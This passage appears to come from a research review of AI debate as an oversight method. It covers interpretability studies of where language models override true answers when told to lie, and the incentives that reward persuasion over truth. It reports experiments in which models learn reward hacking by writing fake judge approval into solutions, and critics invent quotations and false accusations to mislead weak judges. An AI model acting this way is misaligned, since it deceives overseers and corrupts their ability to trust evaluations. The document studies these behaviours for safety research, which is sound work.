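| Gemma 2 9B, deceptive | 16% | 44% | 35% |

If Gemma had just reversed its honest answers, it would have been right on about 5% of the statements with "not", instead of 44%. Some other models barely followed the instruction to be deceptive. Mistral 7B, for example, still assessed 92% of the simple statements correctly.

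Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't make a liar consistent. Suppose A is true and B is false, so "A and B" is false. A model that reverses all three answers says that A is false and that "A and B" is true, which is a contradiction.

### Where the model overrides the true answer

Several experiments have looked for where in a network a lie replaces the truth. Much of this work concerns attention heads, small components in each layer that carry information from one position in the text to another.

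Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, gave Llama 2 70B easy true-or-false statements and told it either to be honest or to lie. With the best lying prompts, it was often right less than 5% of the time. They trained probes on the model's activations when it was honest and tested the probes on its activations when it was lying. In the early and middle layers, many probes still worked, with accuracy reaching 90%. After about layer 23, many probes became much less accurate, some as low as 10%, because the direction that separated true from false had reversed. The model seems to work out the truth first and then reverse it somewhere around layers 19 to 23, much as the toy model does.

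The reversal also involves few components. Campbell and colleagues ran the model on the same statements with an honest prompt and copied activations from that run into the lying one. Copying the activations of 46 attention heads, or 0.9% of the total, raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%. It worked less well on some other topics, where accuracy reached 46% for chemical elements and 40% for inventions. Copying the same heads' activations from the lying run into the honest one made the model lie.

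However, the copied activations came from a run in which the model was about to answer honestly, so they may have brought the honest answer with them. The experiment locates where the model decides its answer, but it doesn't establish that honesty is what remains when the lying stops. (*The Point of No Return* (2026), which looks for the sentence at which a reasoning model commits to deceiving, includes a control for a related problem. It also copies in activations from other deceptive sentences, to check whether the honest source matters or any replacement would do.)

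In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) disabled components instead of replacing them. They gave Llama 3.1 8B prompts such as "Tell a lie. What is the capital of Australia?" and recorded which word each layer predicted. At the formatting markers between the question and the answer, the middle and later layers already predicted wrong cities such as Sydney and Melbourne. Information about Australia reached these markers around layer 10, and information about the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12. The model then used the result around layer 13 to begin its answer. Truthful answers didn't depend on the markers in this way.

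When Huan and colleagues switched off 12 of the model's 1,024 heads and asked it to lie, the model gave false answers no more often than it normally does by mistake. In one example, with all heads on, the model lied as asked and described Jeff Bezos as a line cook from New Orleans. With 20 heads off, it correctly called him the founder of Amazon.

This is the best evidence that the honest answer is the default and lying requires something extra. But some of those heads may carry the instruction to lie, in which case switching them off just makes the model ignore the instruction. A debater that had learned to lie by winning debates wouldn't need an instruction, and nobody has tested whether switching off a few heads would make it honest. Also, if lying takes only a dozen heads, it may not be hard to learn in training.

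### Does lying take more reasoning?

People often take longer to lie than to tell the truth, but a language model does the same amount of computation for every word it produces. The online post *an information theoretic study of lying in llms* makes this point and concludes that many human signs of lying may not apply to models. Any extra effort would have to appear in how the model uses that computation or in how many words it writes before answering.

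Dombrowski and Corlouer (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*, found that models settled on their output in earlier layers when they told the truth, and spread their predictions over more words when they lied. This may just reflect how many answers are available. Australia has one capital but many other cities, so a liar has more to choose from.

Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, measured how much reasoning three models wrote before answering 210 multiple-choice questions. All three wrote less when playing a truth-teller than when playing a liar, by 10% in Gemma 4 E4B, 51% in GPT-OSS-120B and 68% in Qwen 3.5 9B. The 10% figure excludes answers that Gemma gave without any reasoning, which it did on 28% of questions when telling the truth and 6% when lying.

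A third role makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers also told the models to answer without caring whether they were right, and expected this to take the least reasoning because it requires neither working out the truth nor suppressing it. It took about as much as lying, and in Qwen 29% more. So the extra reasoning may come from playing an unusual role. Qwen's reasoning included questions about what a liar should do and whether the instruction was a safety test. A debater trained on thousands of debates would presumably no longer spend reasoning on such questions.

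Choosing among lies also took effort, because each question had one right option and three wrong ones, and the models sometimes compared the wrong ones to find the most convincing. But they never had to keep a story consistent, because the researchers cleared their memory after every question. The extra reasoning is therefore weak evidence about the burden that cross-examination is supposed to impose. It would also affect debate training only if the developers penalised long reasoning or the debater ran out of room to reason.

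### Are deceptive answers less stable?

Deceptive answers seem to be less stable than honest ones, at least in models trained to be helpful and honest. *Think Before You Lie* asked models for recommendations in dilemmas such as whether an employee should correct a manager who praises them for a colleague's analysis, if doing so would cost them a pay rise. It found that deliberation makes the recommendations more honest, and it also tested how easily they change. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, had the model reason again from the start, or added random noise to its activations. In each case, recommendations to deceive changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse.

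Part of this difference could come from how often the models were honest overall, which was about 80% of the time when they answered without reasoning. If a model chose the honest option 80% of the time on every dilemma, independently on each try, then 80% of its deceptive answers would change on a second try, but only 20% of its honest ones. This gap would appear even if deceptive answers were not especially fragile, because rare answers usually change on a second try.

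Another test is harder to explain this way. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning after each sentence and forced it to choose. Even when they compared equal numbers of switches from deception to honesty and from honesty to deception, runs of honest choices lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. The researchers suggest that honest answers occupy a larger region of the model's activation space, so its activations are more likely to end up there as it reasons.

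The text of the reasoning seems to explain less. Another model that read the reasoning with the decision removed could predict honest recommendations about 97% of the time, but did little better than chance on deceptive ones (53%). Reasoning also changed different models' answers from deceptive to honest on mostly different dilemmas, with an overlap of only 17% on average.

If honesty is more stable, a debater that is free to choose its answer may drift towards honesty as it reasons. But the study covered only models that had already been trained in how to behave, and its researchers ask whether that training is what makes deception fragile. Debate training could instead make false answers the more stable ones, because a debater that often wins with them would come to give them more often.

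Reasoning also improves a model's ability to lie when told to. Taylor and Bergen (2025) note in *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?* that models that do better on reasoning tasks deceive better when instructed to, and Huan and colleagues found that larger models and models with stronger reasoning lied better.

### The same representation with different policies

A model's honesty can change a great deal while its internal mechanism for recognising falsehoods stays nearly the same. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied models that agree with a user's mistake, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. In twelve models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and then to users who were right and wrong. Typically, about two thirds of the top heads were the same in both rankings.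 The top heads for instructed lying also overlapped with those for agreeing with mistakes, though usually by less.

In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, switching off the shared heads raised the rate of agreement with users' mistakes from 28% to 81%, but accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%). These heads therefore seem to help the model resist a user who is wrong, which is the kind of effect the hopeful argument depends on.

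But the heads don't guarantee that a model will resist agreeing with users' mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with them 39% of the time. Llama 3.3, which Meta later made from the same base model with different training in how to behave, agreed only 3.5% of the time. The overlap was nearly the same, with 57 of the top 72 heads shared in Llama 3.1 and 51 in Llama 3.3. Both versions had a representation of error, but it affected the answer more in Llama 3.3. If training can strengthen that effect, training a debater with a judge who rewards flattery could presumably weaken it.

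Pandey's results come from a single-author preprint, and other work suggests that less of the representation of truth is shared. For example, Ying and colleagues' truth probes did little better than chance on flattering lies. Training can also change the representations, so results from models not trained to debate may not carry over to debaters.

Agents under competitive pressure can also deceive knowingly. *Evolving Deception* (2026) had agents adapt their strategies as they competed, and used their private reflections to separate deliberate lies from mistakes. Without guidance towards honesty or deception, Gemini explicitly decided to deceive in 80% of turns and Qwen in 60%. Guidance towards honesty worked well on Qwen, but Kimi still chose to deceive about 30% of the time.

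## Does rewarding persuasion favour truth at all?

Rewarding persuasion favours truth only on questions where the true answer is easier to defend to the judge. A capable debater can learn to be honest on those questions and dishonest on the rest.

The case for expecting a persuasion-maximizing policy starts with the reward, which is set by the judge's verdict J(q, t). The verdict's inputs are the question q and the debate transcript t, not the true answer. If a true statement and a false one win equally often, training reinforces both equally, even if the debater knows which is which. Truth can still affect the reward indirectly, because the opponent may refute the false statement or the judge may check it. The claim is only that honesty has no advantage beyond these responses, which could be true even if lies usually lose.

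Having an opponent seems to matter. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training two models to win debates raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while training a single model to persuade the judge unopposed brought no such gain.

### Honest on some questions

Suppose an honest debater beats a liar in 70% of debates on ordinary questions. On one question in five, the judge has a bias against the true answer, and the honest debater wins only 40%. These are a debater's win rates against an opponent who always takes the other side:

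| Policy | Ordinary questions (80%) | Biased judge (20%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 70% | 40% | 64% |
| Always lies | 30% | 60% | 36% |
| Honest only on ordinary questions | 70% | 60% | 68% |

The selective policy is also the best choice when both debaters can choose their answers. Assume that each debater wins half the time when both are honest or both lie. On an ordinary question, honesty is better whatever the opponent does. An honest debater wins 70% of the time against a liar and 50% against an honest opponent, while a liar would win 50% and 30%. When the judge is biased, lying is better whatever the opponent does. A liar wins 60% of the time against an honest opponent and 50% against another liar, while an honest debater would win 50% and 40%. At equilibrium, both debaters therefore tell the truth on ordinary questions and lie when the judge is biased.

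Overall accuracy could hide this. If one side always has to defend the truth, the judge picks the right answer 64% of the time. At the free-choice equilibrium, the judge picks the right answer on all the ordinary questions, which make up 80% of the total. Accuracy is higher, but the judge never hears the true answer on the remaining 20%.

The selective policy works only if the debater can recognise the judge's biases. If it can't, its best policy is to be honest everywhere. Simplicity bias might also favour honesty, since the selective policy gains only four percentage points and needs an extra rule for when to lie. But a debater must already predict the judge's reactions to argue well, so the extra rule may be short.

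### Misleading a judge with true statements

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, the reward is also calculated without the true answer. Both debaters know every feature of the world. Each answers the question with a number from 0 to 1 and argues only by truthfully revealing features. Lying about a feature wouldn't help, because the judge can check one.

By the end, the judge has a belief f̂, the average correct answer across all the worlds that fit the revealed features. A debater who answered a₁ against an opponent's a₂ receives

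u₁ = |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|.

Suppose the true answer is 0.8, but the arguments will leave the judge's belief at 0.3. A debater who answers 0.8 against an opponent's 0.3 receives a reward of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. The debater does better by predicting the judge's final belief than by giving the true answer.

Kovařík and Carey prove that optimal debaters answer this way. The judge's final belief can depend on who speaks first, and the optimal answers are those between the two resulting beliefs. The true answer is sure to win only if both speaking orders lead the judge to it, as they do when there are enough rounds to reveal every relevant feature. If there is even one more relevant feature than the rounds can reveal, the winning answer can be as far from the truth as the scale allows.

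Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound. They all are, but the judge thinks each bolt is as likely to be faulty as sound. With ten rounds, the honest debater can reveal ten sound bolts, which leaves the judge giving the bridge a 1 in 2¹⁰ chance, or about 0.1%, of being safe. The opponent can therefore win by talking only about something irrelevant, such as the paint.

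Other debates stay unsettled until the last argument. If the question is whether an odd number of 20 committee members voted yes, and each vote was equally likely to go either way, the judge gives each answer a 50% chance until the last vote is revealed. If the judge expects yes votes to be very rare, the judge switches between near certainty that the total is even and near certainty that it is odd each time a yes vote is revealed, so whoever speaks last can decide the outcome.

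Kovařík and Carey suggest a warning sign for such cases. If reversing the speaking order changes the debaters' rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth. But this test misses the bridge example, where the judge ends up near zero whoever speaks first.

A debater can also use up the judge's patience with distractions. Someone arguing against a good medicine might reveal that a patient died during the trial. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain that the patient died in a car crash. If each such point takes three facts to explain away, the honest debater can be forced to use three turns for every one its opponent uses. No one has lied in any of these examples, so a test for contradictions would find nothing.

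Truth does better when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence. Each piece multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so the speaking order doesn't matter and each debater's best strategy is to present its strongest evidence. But truth can still lose if the debate is too short. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the false side has three arguments that each multiply the odds in its favour by 4, and the true side has 30 that each multiply the odds in its favour by 1.5. After three rounds, the odds in favour of the true answer are 1.5³/4³, which gives it a probability of about 5%. The true side takes the lead only in the 11th round, although all the evidence together would make its answer 99.97% likely.

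Kovařík and Carey also prove a bound on the error in the winning answer when some features are known to matter much more than others. If each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before, and each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, then the error after N rounds is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋. Here L limits how much the answer can vary between worlds, and ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With L equal to 1, the winning answer is within 1/16 of the truth after 16 rounds and within about a thousandth after 100.

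These results assume that the judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly. If the judge starts from mistaken probabilities, the same reward formula favours whichever debater best predicts the judge's mistaken belief. Kovařík and Carey warn that the failures they constructed for worst-case worlds might then become normal.

### Letting debaters challenge each other

In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that feature debates lack recursion, because neither debater can challenge part of a larger claim. Debaters can only add evidence, so a judge with limited time can settle only problems in P, not those in PSPACE.

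Challenges would solve the bridge problem in one step. The honest debater asks which bolt is faulty, the opponent has to name one, and the judge inspects it. In the voting example, the debaters could state whether each half of the committee cast an odd number of yes votes, then keep dividing the half they disagree about. They would reach a single vote in at most five steps. A similar challenge would limit the medicine debate to the one explanation in dispute. For questions that nobody can divide, the critic saw little harm in a judge who starts and ends at 50%.

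One of the two researchers agreed that challenges would remove these particular examples, but expected similar problems under other rules. Any judge can follow only a limited amount of explanation, and a true answer that needs more will lose. The honest debater would then have to convince the judge that the question is too hard to explain, without giving every debater the same excuse for a weak answer. They also discussed judges with mistaken starting beliefs, whose opinions could swing back and forth even in quite ordinary worlds. The critic replied that every alignment method has to assume the information people provide is partly correct.

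The critic seems right about the examples, but mainly because the debaters in this model know everything. With an obfuscated argument, the honest debater can't tell which half to challenge. Kovařík and Carey thought broad claims and commitments would be critical to debate's success, because consistency should usually favour whoever is describing the real world. They left this for future work, so their theorems don't test it.

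### Would a penalty for inconsistency be enough?

In an online exchange, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that penalising debaters who contradict themselves under cross-examination gives an advantage to any debater with an honest strategy, so training should encourage honesty. A commenter called bhauth replied that if developers already had an honest strategy, they could ask it questions and skip the debate. Shah answered that, according to a theorem about debate, honest answering beats every other strategy under certain rules. Developers don't need to have the honest strategy beforehand, because training is supposed to find it.

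Shah's answer deals with that objection, but the size of the advantage depends on how often liars contradict themselves. On the questions with a biased judge, the liar wins 60% of debates. If the opponent can expose a contradiction in more than one in six of those wins, the liar's win rate falls below 50%, and honesty becomes the better policy there too. If honest debaters also lose a tenth of their wins because real doubt makes them contradict themselves, the opponent has to expose contradictions in about 23% of the liar's wins. Both rates can change, because a liar can avoid the penalty by learning to stay consistent as well as by becoming honest.

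Bhauth also objected that the developers would now be training for two goals, convincing the judge of an assigned answer and not changing position on smaller claims. This is a serious problem when the rules assign sides, because a saved copy only has to agree with the side it was defending. One policy can therefore learn a consistent case for each answer and never be penalised. Shah's argument works better when debaters choose their own answers.

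Bhauth also complained that the penalty is poorly defined, since some smaller claims matter more than others and several may depend on the same one. Recursion partly solves this, because the judge decides the debate on one disputed claim instead of weighing them all. Bhauth worried, too, that debaters might learn to make the same smaller claims for both answers, then assert that these support whichever answer they have to defend. That might help the judge, who would have only one inference left to examine.

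They disagreed mainly about whether the judge could understand the debaters. Bhauth thought that people often can't follow the concepts of someone much more intelligent, even after a long argument. Shah expected a judge to understand them given enough time and explanation, and wanted to keep the gap in intelligence small by using already aligned systems to help supervise slightly stronger ones. He added that arguments between people are far shorter than the ones he had in mind. But that makes his case depend on a very patient judge, and in feature debates a misleading selection of facts can win because the judge's patience is limited.

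### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues have the judge assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which also makes judging easier. The judge can treat any claim both debaters agree on as true, and once one debater has clearly lied, the judge doesn't have to weigh the two cases as a whole.

The assumption may be false, but Barnes and colleagues argue that honesty is still the best strategy if the judge prefers an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, however the judge decides between two liars. They were less sure about training, because both debaters may lie at first. If the judge reliably rewards only complete honesty, a debater that cuts its lies from ten to five may win no more often than before, so training has no gradual path, or gradient, towards honesty.

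A commenter replied that the more blatant liar should get caught sooner. Suppose one debater tells a catchable lie in 10% of rounds and the other in 30%, and the first to be caught alone loses. The more careful debater wins about 79% of the time. Cutting the rate from 30% to 25% against an opponent who stays at 30% raises the win rate from 50% to about 56%, so small improvements also earn more reward.

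This seems to answer the worry about early training, as long as the opponent can already catch blatant lies. But the reward is for telling fewer catchable lies, so replacing half of its blatant lies with subtle ones helps a debater exactly as much as dropping them. The gradient may therefore lead to careful lying and no further towards honesty. The commenter also noted that a debater caught on one point will start arguing that the point is irrelevant, and that much depends on whether the judge accepts this.

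The rule about agreement can fail when the judge is biased, because both debaters may then do best to give the same false answer. A judge who trusts their agreement would become more confident in that answer.

Partial credit could also supply a gradient. In the discussion under abramdemski (2020), *How should AI debate be judged?*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested having the judge state how likely each answer is to be right, and rewarding each debater with the probability of its own answer minus that of its opponent's. A debater that raises the probability of its answer from 30% to 35% would earn more, even if it still loses. However, the reward would depend on what the judge believes.

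A strict penalty for lying may also teach debaters to say very little. But under the rules Christiano described in the same discussion, a debater who justifies its answer beats one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges the other's. He accepted that false justifications might succeed early in training, but expected opponents to learn to challenge them, so that debaters would eventually have to be honest to defend their claims. This depends on surviving a challenge being good evidence of truth, and Christiano said the open research question is what a judge can infer when a claim survives.

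The incentive to be honest can also weaken late in training, as the debaters become more honest. abramdemski pointed out that if the debater who answers first nearly always tells the truth, a judge who knows this may excuse its mistakes, which gives it less reason to stay honest.

### When every argument has a reply

If the judge gives one verdict at the end, a debater who is losing has little reason to stop lying, because it might still get the last word. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* therefore proposes scoring each statement. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems to refute the previous statement, and loses two if the opponent then seems to refute that reply. A debater who concedes loses no further points.

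A reply is worth making only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be refuted. An honest reply with a 60% chance of success and a 20% chance of refutation gains 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. A dishonest reply with chances of 30% and 50% loses 0.7. By the essay's rough estimate, debaters will move towards honesty only if lying is more than twice as hard as telling the truth. A general argument would need a stronger assumption, that even the easiest lie is twice as hard to make convincing as the hardest true refutation.

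In the discussion of the essay, Shah described the worst case, in which every statement, honest or not, has a reply that convinces the judge. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honesty from dishonesty, and under any scoring rule, some policy that lies at least occasionally will do as well as an honest one. Debate can therefore favour truth only if some honest statements have no convincing reply, or if convincing replies to honest statements are harder to find than replies to dishonest ones.

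### Claims that the judge can verify

Verifiable facts are the clearest examples of statements without a convincing reply, and economists have studied how competition affects whether people reveal them. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when competition between interested parties brings out everything a decision maker needs to know. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is well informed and understands the parties' motives. Otherwise, competition is generally not enough, though it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

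For example, suppose a used-car seller has an inspection report with a score from 1 to 10, and can hide the report but not forge it. A shrewd buyer assumes that a hidden report has a low score. A seller with a 10 therefore shows it, a seller with a 9 shows it so that the buyer won't assume a lower one, and so on down the scale. A naive buyer treats a hidden report as average, so sellers with scores of 5 or less hide theirs. If a rival has the same report and gains whenever the seller loses, the rival will show the buyer any low score and the seller will show any high one.

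Debate has this kind of opposition built in because it is zero-sum. It could also benefit from a shrewder judge. The judge in a feature debate is naive, because it updates on the revealed features without considering why a debater chose them. In the bridge example, a shrewd judge would notice that the opponent never pointed to a faulty bolt and conclude that there probably isn't one. This inference works only if the opponent could have found a faulty bolt and had a turn to mention it.

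Debaters differ from the car seller because they can make claims the judge cannot verify and have limited room to present those it can. Both differences can change the effect of competition. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that when hiding or falsifying information is costly, under some conditions each party reveals more if it expects the others to reveal more. When disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party reveals less if it expects the others to reveal more, and an extra party can leave the decision maker worse off. An opponent is therefore more likely to help the judge if debaters find it hard to lie convincingly than if they find it hard to present the truth in a form the judge can check.

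## Do debaters trained to win become more honest?

Debaters trained to win give more correct answers when they can choose what to answer. But when their role is to attack someone else's answer, they learn to do so whether or not it is wrong. Most of the experiments measure only whether answers are correct, and few give evidence of whether a debater says what it believes.

### A proposer that chooses its own answer

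The most relevant test is Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style maths problems. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model's verdicts set the reward.) One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a solution with a final answer. Another copy, the critic, writes a short critique of the solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judges whether the answer is correct.

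The judge gives eight verdicts on each exchange. If six of them favour the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The judge has no answer key, and nobody tells the proposer which answer to defend. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below that and soon exceeded it.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training the proposer. In one, the judge read the solution without any critique. In the other, an answer key set the reward, which gives a rough idea of the best result the model could reach. On new problems, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap:

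(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45.

The larger difference appeared after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit mistakes in whatever sets its reward. With debate, both the proposer's accuracy and the reliability of the judge's verdicts stayed near their peaks for much longer.

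Without a critic, the proposer learned to write imaginary approval into its solutions, in the voice of the judge or the absent critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. In one problem, a boss adds letters 1 to 9 to a pile in order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of the pile. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, counted which of letters 1 to 7 might remain, and answered 2⁷ = 128.

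The secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive at any point in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The proposer's solution included a passage in which the critic "can't find flaws", and the judge accepted the solution.

Debate training didn't produce this habit, although the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The comparison has some weaknesses. It pools four debate runs and three judge-only runs, but includes only one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues also used a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) four times lower for debate, which may have delayed reward hacking regardless of the critic.

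### What the critic learned

Under its usual prompt, the critic was supposed to be an "Honest Broker" that confirmed correct solutions and raised only errors that change the answer. But it received a higher reward whenever the judge rejected the solution. Early in training, it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by late training it rarely did. A critic prompted to give the strongest evidence against the solution came to behave the same way, so the reward seems to have mattered more than the instruction to be honest.

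Some of the critic's objections were good. In one debate, the proposer's answer depended on a value that was impossible given the numbers in the problem, and the critic explained this in under 100 words. But the critic also learned to object to trivial ambiguities, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

The critic behaved worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning privately and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question. Letting the proposer reply made this judge more reliable and the proposer's first answers more accurate, but the replies contained words in all capitals and accusations against the critic.

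The results also depended on limiting the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. The paper concludes that debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. However, a word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error.

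Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie. After training, developers would use only the proposer's first answer, and the critic's job is to make sure that this answer can survive a determined attack. That aim is reasonable for the proposer, but both roles share one set of weights, so the model that developers keep has also learned to make false accusations when prompted to act as a critic. The experiment didn't measure whether this affects the model in other roles.

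It is also unclear how often the critic knew its attacks were false. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned reasonably well. So the critic could probably have learned to recognise many of the correct solutions it attacked. But nobody measured its beliefs during the debates, so some of its false criticisms may have been sincere mistakes.

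Another version rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, as given by an answer key, so the critic had to support correct solutions and refute wrong ones. This removed the incentive to attack every solution, but the critic improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a useful signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely.

### Why correctness pays for only one role

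The proposer has a reason to be right if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. The critic has a reason to attack whenever an attack makes the judge more likely to reject the solution. These invented figures show how often a judge might accept a solution:

| Solution | Critic concedes | Critic attacks | Critic attacks very aggressively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95% | 60% | 20% |
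| Wrong | 70% | 30% | 5% |

A proposer facing an ordinary attack earns 0.60 for a correct solution and 0.30 for a wrong one. A critic facing a correct solution earns 0.05 by conceding and 0.40 by attacking. The proposer therefore does best by giving a correct solution, but the critic does best by attacking every solution, even a correct one.

If the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge rejects four out of five correct solutions, but the proposer still gets four times as much reward by being right as by being wrong. The proposer can therefore keep becoming more accurate while the judge becomes less reliable.

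This happened in a concurrent project that Kenton and colleagues discuss, with similar roles but easier maths problems. The proposals became more accurate, while the critic learned to make spurious criticisms that led a weak judge to reject more correct answers. At DeepMind, the word limit seems to have kept the critic closer to the middle column. Without it, the judge rejected nearly everything, so right and wrong answers would earn similar rewards and the proposer would have little reason to improve.

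In both projects, the proposer could choose its answer, but the critic was effectively assigned a side because its reward always depended on the solution being rejected. A different reward rule might make the critic more honest, for example by penalising it when the proposer shows that a criticism is spurious. But the judge would then have to recognise spurious criticisms, which it was already failing to do.

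### Accuracy and honesty

A proposer that used to believe a wrong answer and now believes the right one has become more accurate, but not more honest. Much of the improvement at DeepMind probably came from the proposer learning mathematics. The scores also depend only on the final answer, so a correct answer with a misleading argument counts as a complete success.

Another of Kenton and colleagues' experiments comes closer to measuring honesty. They told the proposer to solve each problem privately, then hide a mistake in its written solution so that the final answer would be wrong. At first it complied, though not always skilfully, and one solution included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction, and its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with an ordinary prompt.

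Here the proposer had often worked out the right answer and was withholding it, so it probably became more honest as well as more accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win than following the instruction to mislead. This fits the claim that honest answers are simpler to sustain, because a misleading proposer has to solve the problem and then invent a convincing mistake.

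However, the proposer also returned to correct answers when there was no critic. The judge could solve two thirds of the problems itself, which may have been enough to make wrong answers earn less reward than correct ones. With the weakened judge, a proposer without a critic spent about the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, then learned to exploit the judge. The dishonesty also came from a prompt, which Kenton and colleagues call a relatively mild test. A model that had learned to deceive through earlier training might be harder to change.

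When the critic was prompted to mislead the weakened judge, training didn't stop it from inventing arithmetic errors and bluffing. The judge kept accepting its claims, but the proposer's accuracy still improved.

Another result counts against the idea that truth generally has the advantage of being simpler. When an answer key set the reward, the model earned much more on its training problems than on new ones. This gap was smaller when the judge set the reward, and the difference between the two gaps grew when the researchers used only a fifth of the training data. They suggest that a judge has similar weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific. Inserting imaginary approval is a short rule that works on any problem, whereas solving the letter puzzle requires a particular insight. Learning to persuade may therefore be simpler than learning to find the truth,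 but this doesn't show that persuading is simpler than reporting a truth the model has already found.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training debaters is expensive, so in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment tried a substitute that doesn't change the model's weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read them and estimated the probability that each solution was correct.

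The researchers then used best-of-n selection, which means drawing n solutions at random from the pool and keeping the one with the highest score. If a pool contains N solutions and a solution ranks r-th from the bottom, the chance of selecting it is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top-ranked one has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single random draw. Raising n puts more pressure on the proposer to score well with the judge. The researchers could put similar pressure on the critic by selecting the critiques that lowered the judge's score most.

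The main tests used 28 problems in programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, chosen because Sonnet solved them in some, but no more than 60%, of its attempts. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more likely to win and less likely to be correct. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, but selecting the most damaging critiques did not significantly improve on using ordinary ones. A follow-up analysis posted with the study suggests that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while choosing the harshest critique rarely did.

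This suggests that correct answers can gain an advantage from criticism even if the critic isn't trying its hardest to win. But in preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, debate with a critic that didn't learn was no better than having no critic. Perhaps the results differ because training lets a proposer discover tricks that work across many problems, including ones a fixed critic never catches. Best-of-n can only choose among solutions to the problem at hand. Both findings are tentative, and Arcadia Alignment's samples were too small to rule out a modest benefit from a stronger critic.

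The critics in this study had instructions never to concede, and one published example shows how a false statement can lead to a correct verdict. A program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a star-shaped network. For a centre with two endpoints, its formula gives 6. In one critique, the critic also calculated 6 and found no counterexample, so the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic claimed that the right figure was 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

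The right figure is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first endpoint and an average of four more to reach the other. The program was wrong, as the second critic claimed, but the calculation that won the debate was wrong too. Arcadia Alignment presents that calculation as a successful counterexample. Training on such verdicts would reward the critic for the false calculation.

### Debaters with assigned sides

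In earlier experiments, researchers usually told each debater which answer to defend. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't read. When they used best-of-n to make the debaters more persuasive, the judge became more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained debaters through self-play, which improved the judge's accuracy. As Kenton and colleagues note, those debaters had to argue for a wrong answer half the time. Both studies suggest that greater persuasive skill helped the true side more than the false side. Neither could show debaters becoming honest, because every debate required one debater to defend a false answer.

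Carro and colleagues did measure what their debaters believed, though they prompted the models instead of training them. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. In the debates where both sides spoke at once, each model argued for both positions on all 145 questions, with three turns of about 200 words. The researchers calculated Elo ratings, which measure strength from wins and losses, as in chess. All four models had higher ratings when they defended the position they had said they believed. The same advantage appeared when a model argued to the judge without an opponent.

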